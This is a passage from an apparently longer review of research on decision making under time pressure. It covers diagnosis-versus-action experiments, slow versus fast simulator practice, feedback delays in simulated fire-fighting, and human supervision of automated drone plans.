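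Asking a question also takes time, but the June students had not responded to this. A question that takes 1 second uses up 4% of the time from full fitness to collapse at the low speed and 12% at the high speed. Nobody tells controllers this, so they would have to work it out from the slope of a graph. In 1996, Kerstholt named two likely reasons for the poor choices: people found it hard to weigh the cost of information against its diagnostic value, and they neglected the time dimension.

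The price of information also affected when people began. They started soon after the decline set in when questions were cheap, but when questions were expensive they waited longer to avoid paying for false alarms, and then had to work harder to finish in time. A high price therefore saved time by encouraging people to skip the diagnosis, but also used up time by encouraging them to start later.

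Kerstholt suggested a broader explanation in the June report. People may first decide what kind of problem they are facing and, if it looks like diagnosis, follow the rule of inferring before acting. On this account, they still follow that rule when they later work faster or ask fewer questions. The training would have strengthened this effect, because the students had made an average of 205 practice diagnoses before they first looked after an athlete. However, 14 of the 40 students still never asked a question.

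### Correcting mistakes at three speeds

An action-oriented strategy depends on having a second chance if the first action fails. In the comparison by Kerstholt and Pieters, only the students with the graph had a second chance, and it earned them more money at the lowest speed but not at the highest. The others made diagnoses in an imaginary first-aid post, while a bar filled up to show the time limit. Half of them learned after each diagnosis whether it was correct, but this made no difference.

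If a student waits half of the available time to see whether a decline reverses, 8 of 16 seconds remain at the lowest speed, but only 2 of 4 at the highest. In 2 seconds the student can make at most one attempt, and the graph is then useful mainly for showing that the attempt failed.

The students with the graph also took longer between the last question and the treatment, and their treatments matched the symptoms less well. Kerstholt and Pieters concluded that people put in less effort when they can correct their mistakes. Saving effort this way is reasonable at low speed. As the pace increased, the students with the graph sped up more than the others, but the gap in accuracy remained the same.

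The accuracy measure may exaggerate this gap because it was based only on the symptoms and included a false alarm as a possible explanation. Suppose a student learns that the athlete does not feel sick, sees her fitness fall below 50 and gives her a drink. From the symptom alone, the probability of a false alarm is 64% and that of a metabolic problem is 21%, so the student loses 0.43 on a scale where 0 is perfect. But the graph has already ruled out a false alarm, so the drink is the best choice. Only students with a graph could be penalized for a correct choice in this way.

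That objection does not affect the main result, because the earnings do not depend on how the researchers judged the students' reasoning. All the students in both versions kept to the same kind of strategy, and how thoroughly they carried it out depended on how much time they had.

### When diagnosis should come first

People can guess in the athlete task with little penalty, because a wrong treatment costs 1 guilder and does the athlete no harm, and the graph shows at once whether a treatment has worked. In medicine, a wrong treatment can harm the patient, and the doctor may not see at once whether a treatment has worked. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives doctors a rule based on two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the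 upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only in between. The thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is, and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

A simplified version shows what happens when the patient is getting worse. Suppose that the test is always right and that its only drawback is the delay. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *H* the harm done by treating somebody who does not have it, and *d* the part of the treatment's benefit that a sick patient loses during the test. Treating at once harms the healthy, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Testing first harms the sick, at an expected cost of *p* × *d*. Treating at once is better when

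*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *d*).

If the full benefit of the treatment is 10, the threshold moves as follows.

| Benefit lost during the test | Threshold if a wrong treatment does 5 units of harm | Threshold if it does 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 33% | 91% |

A faster disease increases *d* and lowers the threshold, so the doctor should act on weaker evidence. In the last row, the test comes too late to help, so the doctor can only choose between treating the patient and not treating. Speed does not justify guessing when the wrong action does great harm, as in the right-hand column. There, the doctor should be about 91% sure before treating, even with no time to test.

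The rule assumes that the controller can tell afterwards whether an action has worked. If the effect is slow or hard to read, a failed first attempt provides little guidance for the second. If two remedies are given in quick succession, it can be impossible to tell which one helped. An action can also destroy evidence, as when an antibiotic given before a blood sample is taken prevents the laboratory from detecting the infection. The decision aid in Kleinmuntz and Thomas's experiment made the patient's response easier to interpret. Without such an aid, diagnosing first has an advantage even if wrong treatments are harmless.

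The crew of the warship *Vincennes* risked great harm whether they fired or waited. If the approaching aircraft was hostile, waiting endangered several hundred crew members. It was in fact an airliner, and shooting it down killed all 290 people on board. With *H* and *d* of roughly similar size, the threshold lies around one half, so the decision depended mostly on how likely an attack seemed. The crew misjudged that likelihood. They reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's own recordings later showed that it had been climbing. They had also sent radio warnings, which could do no harm, but the silence that followed was hard to interpret. It could have come from an attacker or from an airliner whose pilots had not realised that the calls were meant for them.

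### Recognising the situation

Experienced people may escape part of the dilemma by diagnosing almost instantly. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes recognition-primed decisions, in which a person recognises a situation as typical and knows a typical response to it. Before acting, the person imagines carrying out the response to see whether it would work. A fire commander who recognises a certain kind of fire, for example, does not need to list and compare options.

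For the water tank, recognition shortens the 6 seconds of diagnosis and the 2 seconds of deciding. Imagining the result of an action also provides some of the information that an action-oriented strategy gets from trying things out, which is valuable when a wrong action would be irreversible. But the accuracy of the imagined result depends on how well the person understands the system, and the real system may respond differently.

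Kerstholt suggested that practice had begun to make the June students' decisions more like this, which could explain why the better-trained group reasoned as well under pressure as without it. Half an hour of training is very short by Klein's standards. But the quick rule for the slow athlete (red in the face, so cool her and then give her a drink) is easy to learn and requires no calculation. Someone who had prepared it in advance could use the symptoms without losing much time.

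Recognition can also go wrong. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) analyses how 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees, whom Rudolph had observed, behaved in a simulated operating theatre. Their patient, a computer-controlled dummy, needed an urgent appendectomy, and her blood oxygen was slowly falling. The cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, but several explanations seemed plausible at first, including asthma and a collapsed lung. Treating anything other than the blockage brought no lasting improvement.

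Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups according to how they went about the problem.

| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Doctors who cleared the airway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

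The fixated doctors quickly found a plausible explanation and kept returning to it although the signs contradicted it. The vagabonding doctors considered more possibilities, which is the usual advice for avoiding this mistake, but none of them solved the problem either, because they moved to the next idea before they had done enough to rule out the last one. The adaptive doctors worked through several steps of a standard procedure for the diagnosis they had in mind and used the results to decide whether to keep it.

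Many of these steps were treatments and tests at the same time. In the athlete task, a question provides information and a treatment changes the athlete's condition, so Kerstholt could classify each decline by which came first. In the operating theatre, doctors who acted on a suspected diagnosis also collected evidence that could prove it wrong. The successful doctors would be hard to classify as either diagnosing first or acting first.

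Morrison and colleagues turned this account into a mathematical model. Each action produces new signs, which make the leading diagnosis seem more or less plausible. But the more plausible a diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new signs, so an early diagnosis can reinforce itself until contrary evidence has no effect. According to the model, some such process is necessary, because a doctor who never settled on a diagnosis would not pursue any diagnosis far enough to test it. The table alone is not enough to confirm this. Nine doctors found the correct diagnosis, the same number as in the adaptive group, and persistence may have been easier for those who had already thought of the right diagnosis.

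In the early 1990s, the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel proposed a more general account of how time pressure affects control, based on four control modes. In the strategic mode, people plan ahead and consider wider goals. In the tactical mode, they follow a known procedure. In the opportunistic mode, they respond to whatever stands out at the moment. In the scrambled mode, they choose their next action almost at random. How much time people think they have is one of the main influences on their mode, and people who feel short of time tend to shift from planning towards reacting.

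The athlete experiments were not designed to test this idea, and they support it only in part. Going from 25 seconds to 8.3 did not change how often students acted without asking, and they still followed a recognisable procedure, only faster. In the study by Kerstholt and Pieters, however, students with the graph asked poor first questions at the highest speed, which looks more like disorder. The share of their first questions that asked whether the athlete was tired rose from 3% at the lowest speed to 14% at the highest, although the answer revealed almost nothing about the cause. Students without the graph had the same 4 seconds but hardly ever asked this.

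## The water plant task: practising at a slow or a fast pace

Longer practice made Kerstholt's students better at saving athletes, but it did not change their strategy. Anyone who trains people for a fast system also has to decide how fast the practice version should run. At the real pace, a trainee who can barely keep up has little time to see why something went wrong. Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University compared slow and fast practice in a microworld, the Water Purification Plant.

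### Five pumps and a running clock

The screen shows a network of tanks joined by pipes. Water must pass from tank to tank and leave the network before a deadline, which differs between chains of tanks. The player opens and closes the pumps, but only five can run at once, so running a pump on one chain leaves fewer for the others. More water can arrive in any tank at any moment, on a schedule the player does not know. A pump also needs a short cleaning period whenever the player switches it, so reversing a decision wastes capacity.

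Water at the far end of a chain has to pass through several tanks, so the player may need to start moving it long before its deadline, even while another deadline looks more urgent. Gonzalez explains in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Enhancing Dynamic Decisions* that the plant is a disguised version of a real scheduling problem at the United States Postal Service.

At the fast pace, eight simulated hours pass in 8 minutes. At the slow pace they take 24 minutes, so the player has three times as long to deal with the same number of events.

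Each trial involves 1,080 gallons of water, and the score is the percentage that leaves in time. To find a sensible minimum score, Gonzalez, in *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making* (2005), ran a program that chose pumps at random but never left one idle. It averaged 83%. The best person in her experiment averaged 95% in the final test, only about 12 points more than the program.

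### Four slow trials or twelve fast ones

*Learning to make decisions in dynamic environments* (Gonzalez, 2004) reports an experiment with 33 university students, who all practised for 48 minutes a day on two consecutive days. One group played two slow trials a day and the other six fast ones. On the third day, everyone played six fast trials.

Gonzalez reports in *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games* that the slow group did better on the third day, although it had completed only 4 practice trials and the fast group 12. She drew the training rule "slow is fast" from this result.

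The advantage may have been small. Dalkıran (2006) reports in *Scuba Diving Simulator* that the slow group was ahead in the same experiment, but that pace had no statistically significant overall effect on scores. Pace did affect how scores changed over the three days, though this effect depended on the students' cognitive ability. The evidence that slow practice led to more improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to higher scores.

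The 2005 study used the same schedule and added a group with extra work. These people practised at the slow pace while watching lights and gauges for faults and retuning a radio whenever they heard their own call sign. All 51 participants then took the same fast test, with no extra tasks.

| | Slow practice | Fast practice | Slow practice with extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a practice trial | 24 minutes | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
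| Practice trials in two days | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Total practice time | 96 minutes | 96 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Fast trials on the third day | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Significant improvement from practice to test | yes | no | no |

Across the three groups, scores averaged 84% in practice and 88% in the test, so the average player missed about 173 gallons per practice trial and 130 per test trial, compared with 184 for the random program.

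Comparing the slow and fast groups by how much they improved favours the slow group. Each person's practice score was an average over all the practice trials. The slow group's average covered their first four attempts, when they were still learning the basics, while the fast group's covered twelve. Much of what the fast group learned may therefore have already raised their practice scores, leaving less room for improvement in the test.

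This problem does not affect the group with extra tasks, because it also had four slow practice trials. The test should have been easier for this group in one respect, since its members no longer had to watch gauges or listen to the radio. Yet they did not improve significantly, and the slow group improved significantly more. Free attention during practice therefore seems to matter, as well as pace.

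The 2004 and 2005 studies may have shared participants. The statistics in the 2005 article imply that 19 people practised slowly and 14 practised fast. The total of 33 matches the number of participants in the 2004 study, and the trial lengths and schedule also match. However, Gonzalez describes the earlier study as "different but related". If the same people appear in both, there has been only one comparison of slow and fast practice.

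### Who gained from the slow pace

Before practising, everyone in the 2005 study took Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test with 60 picture puzzles. People with lower scores improved a great deal after slow practice, but not after fast practice or practice with extra tasks. People with higher scores who practised slowly performed best, both in practice and in the test afterwards.

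Gonzalez concluded that a heavy workload does more harm to the improvement of less able people. As part of her evidence, she reports that the less able members of the slow group improved significantly more than the abler ones, but the figures she gives correspond to a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison across all three groups does meet that threshold.

However, ability predicted the scores themselves strongly in the slow group but not reliably in the other two groups combined. Perhaps the heavier workload in those groups kept more able people from fully using their ability. If so, slow practice helps weaker trainees improve without bringing everyone to the same level.

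Ability also explained less of the difference between people than Gonzalez reports. She gives 0.283 as the share of the variation in scores that ability accounts for, but her other figures fit only if 0.283 is the correlation, which would make the share about 8%. Everyone in the experiment solved at least 45 of the 60 puzzles, so the study offers little evidence about people who find such puzzles hard.

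### Storing situations and their outcomes

Gonzalez uses instance-based learning theory to explain why a few slow trials might teach more than many fast ones. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere (2003) developed the theory using the water plant task in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making*. According to the theory, people get better at a dynamic task mainly by collecting examples, called instances. Each instance consists of a situation, the decision made and how well that decision turned out.

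A beginner has no useful instances and falls back on a simple rule, such as serving the earliest deadline. Every decision then adds to the store. With experience, the player goes through these steps:

1. Recognition: the present situation brings similar past ones to mind. Recent and frequent instances come to mind most easily.
2. Judgment: the player estimates the value of an option by averaging the outcomes of the instances that came to mind, giving more weight to some than to others.
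3. Choice: the player decides whether to consider another option or to stop and take the best one so far. Lack of time can force the player to stop.
4. Execution: the player carries out the decision, which changes the plant.
5. Feedback: the player sees the result and corrects the stored value of the decision.

Suppose a player is thinking of opening a pump and remembers opening one in two similar situations. In the first, 10 gallons missed the deadline, and in the second, 40 did. If the two situations have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 gallons. If the same calculation gives 25 gallons for leaving the pump closed, the player opens it.

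There is some evidence that people do move from rules to instances. Lerch (2002), in *Learning and Cognitive Modeling in Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making*, reports that people improved while following decision rules less closely and less consistently. If they had only been getting better at applying a rule, they would have followed it more closely.

In *Verbal Protocols in Real-Time Dynamic Decision-Making*, Gonzalez recorded two beginners and two more experienced players explaining their decisions as they watched a replay of their own last trial. The beginners had missed an average of 224.5 gallons per trial, while the experienced players, who had played 19 trials, had missed an average of 114.6.

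The beginners talked mostly about the earliest deadlines and often switched pumps on and off, which reduced their cleaning time. The two experienced players spread their attention over early and late deadlines, made fewer changes and mentioned waiting twice as often. They also better understood how long water takes to travel from deep in the network. Both had practised only at the fast pace, so fast practice can evidently teach a good deal, but its effect can't be compared with that of slow practice from these two players alone.

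### How a fast pace could limit learning

In the 2005 experiment, people made an average of 43.6 decisions per trial. If that number was similar at both paces, they made a decision about every 33 seconds in slow trials and every 11 seconds in fast ones. If considering an option takes 5 seconds, they had time for six options per decision at the slow pace and two at the fast pace. Gonzalez argues that people who practise slowly therefore consider and store more alternatives, and have a better chance of finding a good one. They can draw on this larger store when the pace later increases.

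This explanation doesn't account for both groups having practised for 96 minutes. A player who considers two options per decision over twelve fast trials considers as many in total as one who considers six per decision over four slow trials. The slow group would consider more options in total only if each decision also took some time that didn't depend on the number of options considered.

That is plausible, because players have to read the screen and operate the pumps. If this takes 5 seconds per decision, the slow group has 28 seconds left, enough to consider five options, and the fast group has 6 seconds left, enough for one. Over the two days, the slow group would consider about 870 options and the fast group about 520. The fast group would also rarely compare two options in the same situation.

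On the other hand, the fast group would carry out three times as many decisions and see their results. The theory does not settle the details that determine whether considering more options helps more than seeing more results. Gonzalez (2023) herself describes the theory as precise in some aspects and vague in others.

The group with extra tasks also had 33 seconds per decision but spent some of it on the gauges and the radio. This group did not improve, which fits Lerch's conclusion that people need spare mental capacity to store and refine instances while they work.

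If trainees need examples, they could also get them by watching. Gonzalez compared four ways of learning a dynamic task. One group saw only its results, one received a detailed breakdown of its results, one watched replays of its own play, and one watched replays of a highly skilled player. The next day, without these aids, only the group that had watched the skilled player did better than the group that had seen only its results. The detailed breakdown slowed learning at first. Gonzalez thinks this was because people spent time studying it that they could have used to consider more options.

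### Changing the speed of a dive

The practice experiments changed the pace during training and then tested everyone at the same speed. A diving simulator built by Evrim Dalkıran at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul shows what happens when the test itself runs faster. The player must keep a diver at a depth of 10 metres by letting air into or out of a vest. When the diver sinks, the higher water pressure compresses the air, which makes the diver sink faster. When the diver rises, the air expands and the diver rises faster, so small mistakes grow.

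A dive of 90 simulated seconds took 290 real seconds in the slow version and 143 in the fast one, so even the fast version ran more slowly than a real dive. Sixteen people each made eight dives, one for each combination of speed (slow or fast), air flow (weak or strong) and equipment delays (present or absent).

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 10 metres, starting at that depth | 1.6 metres | 1.9 metres |
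| Average distance from 10 metres, starting at the surface | 2.4 metres | 2.7 metres |

The difference was statistically significant for the eight people who started at 10 metres but not quite significant for the eight who started at the surface. In both groups, the diver also bobbed up and down significantly more at the higher speed. Delays in the equipment did considerably more harm than speed.

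For those who started at 10 metres, speed increased the bobbing mainly when the airflow was strong. Pressing the control for one real second adds 0.31 litres of air in the slow version with a weak flow and 1.92 litres in the fast version with a strong flow, so the same small timing error changes the amount of air about six times as much in the latter.

Dalkıran's main experiment could not show whether slow practice prepares people for fast control, because each player tried every version only once. In further experiments, players repeated a single version six times. *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure*, a 2008 paper on the simulator, reports that the harm from delays decreased with practice and that experienced scuba divers did not perform significantly better than other people.

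Some players could pause the simulation to think, but this did not improve their results significantly. The comparison apparently included only 13 players and could have missed a real benefit. Still, several players in the main experiment said that speed was not why they struggled. Extra time may be of little help to someone who does not understand how the diver will respond.

Andreas Größler found similarly mixed effects in an exploratory study, *The Influence of Decision Time on Performance*. Players tried to keep populations of predators and prey high and stable. The group with 0.8 seconds per simulated period did slightly better than the group with 1.6 seconds, although the difference was not significant. Größler suggested that an easy task may become boring if it runs too slowly.

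He then had people manage a simulated copy shop with 15 seconds, 60 seconds or ample time for each period. According to Dalkıran's summary, people with 15 seconds performed worse than the others, while those with 60 seconds did about as well as those with ample time. No group improved significantly on tests of knowledge about the shop, so the experiment cannot show whether the pace affected learning.

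### From the simulator to a fast job

Gonzalez recommends that trainees in fields such as disaster and emergency response practise slowly before they move on to realistic conditions. The evidence for this recommendation is thin because her participants were mostly students, learned a single task, and took the test the day after their last practice session. Nobody knows whether the slow group would still have been ahead a month later or after another dozen fast trials.

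Slow practice is also more promising for learning to diagnose and decide than for learning timed movements. In the water plant, the player has to learn which tank to serve and when to start, measured in simulated hours. That knowledge remains correct when the clock runs faster. In the diving simulator, the player also has to learn how long to press the control. Somebody who learns this in the slow version would add about twice as much air as intended in the fast one.

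*An Interactive Dynamic ‘Diving Simulator’ to Train Novice Scuba Divers* describes a later project that turned Dalkıran's simulator into a more realistic training game, with fins, improved equations and instructor divers. A useful trial would train novices at different simulator speeds and then test their buoyancy control in real water, where the dive can't be slowed down.

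## The forest fire task: delayed orders and local decisions

In Dalkıran's diving simulator, delays in the equipment did more harm than speed. Berndt Brehmer had begun studying delays in the 1980s with a simulated forest fire, which the player fights by giving orders to others. In *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems*, Brehmer (1989) considers some delay inevitable in any complex dynamic system and notes that in some industrial processes the effects of an adjustment show only hours later.

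### Commanding from a distance

Leif Løvborg and Brehmer designed the version called NEWFIRE. The player is a fire chief at a command post who has eight fire-fighting units and a map of 18 by 18 squares with a base in the middle. A spotter plane reports each fire, and burning squares turn red. The fire spreads in the direction of the wind, and moves faster when the wind is stronger.

The player clicks a unit and then its destination. The unit moves one square per time step (10 or 20 seconds, depending on the experiment), spends one more step setting up, and then fights the fire in its own square. Two units on one square work no faster than one, so a fire that covers four squares needs four units. The trial ends when the fire is out or has destroyed the base or the whole forest.

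The fire keeps growing while the units travel, so the player often has to send some of them to squares that are still green. But a very distant fire may burn out before any unit arrives.

### Three kinds of delay

Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds of delay:

- An information delay is the time between an event and the report of it.
- Dead time is the time between a decision and the moment the system starts to respond. In the fire task, it comes from the slow transmission of orders.
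- A time constant is the time an action needs to take effect. In the fire task, it consists of travelling, setting up and putting out the fire.

Suppose the chief's screen shows two burning squares, the fire spreads to one more square every minute, and each burning square needs one unit. The chief takes a minute to decide. Each row of the table adds one delay to those above it.

| Delay | Total time before the units start work | Burning squares by then |
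|---|---|---|
| Deciding (1 minute) | 1 minute | 3 |
| Travelling and setting up (2 minutes) | 3 minutes | 5 |
| Slow transmission of the order (1 minute) | 4 minutes | 6 |
| Late report (2 minutes) | 6 minutes | 8 |

A chief who sends two units, to match the two burning squares on the screen, sends too few in every row. With all the delays combined, the fire needs all eight units. One more minute of any delay would create a speed mismatch, because nine squares would be burning when the eight units arrived.

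Each delay adds to the time required in the same way, and the chief experiences all of them as a wait between a decision and its result, but they call for different responses. If an order is slow to arrive, nothing moves at first, and the chief may wrongly conclude that the order got lost and repeat it. If reports are late, the screen is out of date: it shows two burning squares when there are already four, and it still shows a fire for two minutes after the units have put it out. A chief who trusts the screen will send too few units at the start and unnecessary ones at the end.

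### Late reports and slow orders

In Brehmer's early experiments, players soon learned to allow for travel time by sending many units at once, but they had considerable trouble with slow orders and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this is because players can see a unit crossing the map but have to infer that a report is old.

In a 1991 study of complexity and feedback delay, Brehmer and Allard tested whether people work differently when delays cause trouble. According to Hsiao and Richardson, players facing delays did not spend more time on their decisions, use information differently, or delegate more decisions, although delegating more might have helped them cope. With practice, they changed how they used information, but not how much they delegated. The finding on decision time is uncertain, because players in an experiment Brehmer published in 1990 took longer when there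 were delays.

Warning people about delays does not seem to help much. Brehmer reported in 1995 that players who knew about the delays in advance did no better than others. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, describes a similar result from a task in which people controlled a temperature over 1,200 cycles. Longer delays made control worse, and telling half of the participants what delay to expect made no difference. People eventually managed to control the temperature even with the longest delay, so the delay apparently only slowed their learning.

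A warning about a delay may fail because the controller must also keep track of orders that have not yet taken effect and subtract them from what still needs doing. Iglesias, Del Castillo and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge-based Modeling in Dynamic Decision Making*, looked for signs that people do this. Forty people tried to keep a simulated water tank at a set level, but their orders to add or remove water took effect two or three periods late. A computer model predicted their decisions moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 for the shorter delay and 0.44 for the longer one. Adding each player's orders from two and three periods earlier to the model did not improve its predictions, so players seem to have acted as if there were no delay.

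This evidence is indirect. The model used the same settings for everyone, so it could have missed a few players who did track their orders. One player also ordered about a billion gallons for a tank that should have held six, and such extreme orders can distort a correlation.

### Do players learn how long their units take?

A player who sends many units at once might have learned roughly how far a fire spreads while the units travel, or might simply be sending everything available. Brehmer and Nählinder tried to find out which by comparing fires that needed different numbers of units.

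Ten students each fought 28 fires. Eight fires started one or two squares from the nearest unit, and one unit was enough for each. Another eight started five or six squares away and needed four units. The remaining 12 were meant to make the series less predictable, and some involved a second fire, which gave players a reason to keep units in reserve.

On average, players sent 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They lost one square per near fire, which was the minimum. They lost 5.7 squares per distant fire, although correct orders would have limited the loss to four. Players sent enough units to the distant fires, so they probably sent some of them to the wrong squares.

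The players had also made the problem easier. Each fire broke out 40 seconds after the start, and they used this time to spread almost all their units over the forest, away from the base. With the units in these positions, the fires no longer needed exactly one or four of them, so the experiment could not show how precisely the players had judged the delay.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and Nählinder therefore did not let players move units before a fire started. Forty students fought 20 fires each, with the cost of using the units on display. Over the session, the number of units they sent in the first time step rose from 1.6 to 2.5, but they sent no more to fires that needed four units than to fires that needed one. The more successful half sent more units to both kinds of fire but did not distinguish between them any better. Brehmer and Nählinder concluded that players had learned a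 general rule to respond quickly and with many units, but not the time constants.

However, their measure may have understated what players knew. It counted only the units sent in the first 10-second time step, and each unit takes two clicks to send, so some players may not have had time to send four units to a distant fire. Still, a player who recognised a near fire could have stopped after one unit, and on average players sent more.

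Performance was much worse than in the first experiment.

| | Players could move units before the fire | Players had to wait for the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 40 |
| Length of a time step | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Fires that destroyed the base | 0.7% | 11% |
| Average loss at the end of the session | 2 squares | 38 squares (34 elsewhere in the paper) |

Brehmer and Nählinder attribute the difference to the ban on moving units early. The gap in squares lost looks larger than it was, because they counted a lost base as the loss of all 324 squares in the second experiment but left such cases out of the averages in the first. This rule adds an average of 34 squares per fire across all 800 fires of the second experiment. The difference in lost bases doesn't depend on the scoring, but the ban may not fully explain it. Players in the second experiment also had half as much real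 time per step, which Brehmer and Nählinder considered unimportant. A better test would compare players with and without the ban at the same pace.

It is also hard to say whether players were wrong to send so many units. The costs shown on the screen covered only the units' actions, such as 2 money units for each step of travel, and not burnt forest. Sending three units to a fire that needs only one is wasteful, but players can lose the base if they send one to a fire that needs four. The waste becomes dangerous mainly when a second fire breaks out while the units are busy with the first.

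Stress can also affect how many units people send. Funke summarises an experiment by Dietrich Dörner and a colleague in which players had to manage five fires under time pressure, and some players heard loud background noise. Those who heard the noise were more likely to send the wrong number of units and to react to events instead of anticipating them. The noise did not change how often players succeeded or how many mistakes they made.

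### Relying on how common each fire is

A fire chief who hasn't learned the time constants might still manage by remembering which response is usually right. The British psychologist James Reason called this frequency gambling. Fire chiefs told Brehmer that most fires are alike and take little thought, but that a few, perhaps 5%, are very difficult. A chief who relies on frequency would do well on the common fires but not on the difficult ones.

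Brehmer and Elg tested the idea with 46 students in Uppsala. Every fire needed one or two units, depending on the wind and on where the units were. For example, a unit that needs four time steps to reach a fire and set up can deal with it alone if the fire takes six steps to spread, but not if the fire spreads in three. Players gave only the first orders for each fire. During 60 practice fires, the program showed them the best solution whenever they were wrong. For half of the players, 80% of the practice fires needed one unit, and for the others, 80% needed two. Everyone then faced 30 test fires, half of each kind, without being told whether they were right.

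| | Mostly one-unit fires in practice | Mostly two-unit fires in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sent two units when one was enough | 16% | 49% |
| Sent two units when two were necessary | 73% | 92% |
| Correct decisions over all test fires | 79% | 72% |

A player who relied only on frequency would treat both kinds of test fire alike and be right half the time. Both groups did much better, so they had learned something about the time constants. Brehmer and Elg concluded that players had learned them imperfectly and, when in doubt, had followed a rule of "better safe than sorry", since sending an unneeded second unit wastes a little, whereas sending one unit too few means losing control of the fire. The feedback during practice did not justify this caution, because it counted both mistakes as equally wrong.

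Caution cannot fully explain these decisions, though. Both groups faced the same kinds of test fire and the same consequences, but one group sent two units to about 70% of the fires and the other to about 45%. The only planned difference between the groups was what they had seen in practice, so how often they had seen small and large fires probably did influence them, although it did not replace judgment. This influence was more dangerous for the group that had practised mostly on small fires, which sent too few units to 27% of the larger ones. If one fire in five were large, as in that group's practice, about 5 fires in every 100 would get out of control.

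### Fast decisions for the units, slow ones for the commander

Spreading the units out before a fire starts shortens their journey, but it does not speed up reports or orders. A chief can avoid both delays by letting the units decide for themselves. In the earlier example, a unit leader on the spot sees the fire and needs no order, so the only delays are one minute to decide and two minutes to travel and set up. Five squares are burning when the units start work, compared with eight when the distant chief decides.

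The leader on the spot, however, sees only part of the forest and commands only some of the units. Suppose two leaders have four units each, so neither can put out a five-square fire alone. If one asks the other for help and they take two minutes to agree before anyone sets out, the fire will have grown to seven squares, and the neighbour will have to send three units instead of one. Both leaders might also rush to the same fire and leave the rest of the forest unprotected.

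A commander can settle such matters in advance, for example with a standing rule that the neighbour sends one unit whenever the alarm sounds. The commander can also decide where units wait, how many stay in reserve and what to save first. These decisions depend on the terrain and the season, so a few minutes' delay does them little harm. The choice of which square to attack next cannot wait that long, so the commander leaves it to the units. Real fire services divide the work in a similar way, with planners deciding on the stations years ahead and crews deciding what to do at the fire. Brehmer and Elg note that many American cities require stations to be close enough for crews to reach any burning house within a set number of minutes.

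In 1995, Brehmer and Peter Svenmarck compared two ways of organising a team in a real-time fire task. In one, all the players could communicate with one another and nobody was in charge. In the other, a commander with complete information directed the others. Hsiao and Richardson report that Brehmer and Svenmarck expected the teams with a commander to do better and decide faster. Those teams did better, but by less than expected, and they took about as long to decide as the teams without a commander.

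Teams without a commander therefore performed somewhat worse but were not reliably slower. The result does not show whether the commander's authority or overview made the difference, because the same person had both. Testing a team of equals who could all see the whole map would help to separate the two. The comparison also provides little evidence about commanders who set the plan and leave the fast decisions to others, because here the commander took part in the firefighting as it happened.

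In 1998 Brehmer published another study of the same two forms of organisation under time pressure, which Brehmer and Nählinder cite as evidence that players have trouble predicting how a fire will spread. This is a further reason to let units decide locally, since a leader who can act within three minutes does not have to predict as far ahead as a chief who needs six.

A computer simulation supports combining a commander with independent units. The Santa Fe Institute's *Hierarchical organizations need worker autonomy to thrive in dynamic environments* (2024) describes how Stan Rhodes, Stefani Crabtree and Jacob Freeman simulated organisations whose workers knew local conditions and whose managers knew the overall situation. Conditions changed either everywhere at once or at different times in different places. Organisations with a hierarchy did better in most cases, if the workers had some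 autonomy. But the workers and managers were computer programs, so the simulation cannot show whether human managers would grant that autonomy.

Brehmer and Allard's players did not delegate more when delays gave them a reason to. They may not have realised that the delays were causing their difficulties, or they may have been reluctant to give up control while things were going badly. Delegating more is not always better, and Dörner counted inappropriate delegation among the typical habits of people who fail at such tasks. A commander who delegates has to judge in advance which decisions the units can make well on their own, as do people who delegate work to AI agents. Late reports make this judgment harder, because the commander will be slow to notice a unit's mistakes.

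## Drones and automated cars: when the automation sets the pace

Operators of unmanned vehicles can leave fast decisions to software, which is far quicker than the unit leaders a fire commander relies on. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe a planning program that can divide ten tasks among four vehicles in less than a second. Human guidance still improved the vehicles' performance by up to 50%, though it did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast, exact calculation. There is good reason to keep a person involved, but nobody can review a new plan every second, so the designer has to decide how often to interrupt the operator. In automated cars, the designer also has to decide how much warning to give a driver who may have stopped watching the road.

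### Reviewing plans every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Mary Cummings and her group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a simulated military mission to study what happens when the automation sets the pace. An operator supervises several vehicles of different types, which search an area for hidden targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. The operator decides where to search, identifies targets from camera images and approves every weapon launch. The vehicles divide the approved tasks among themselves.

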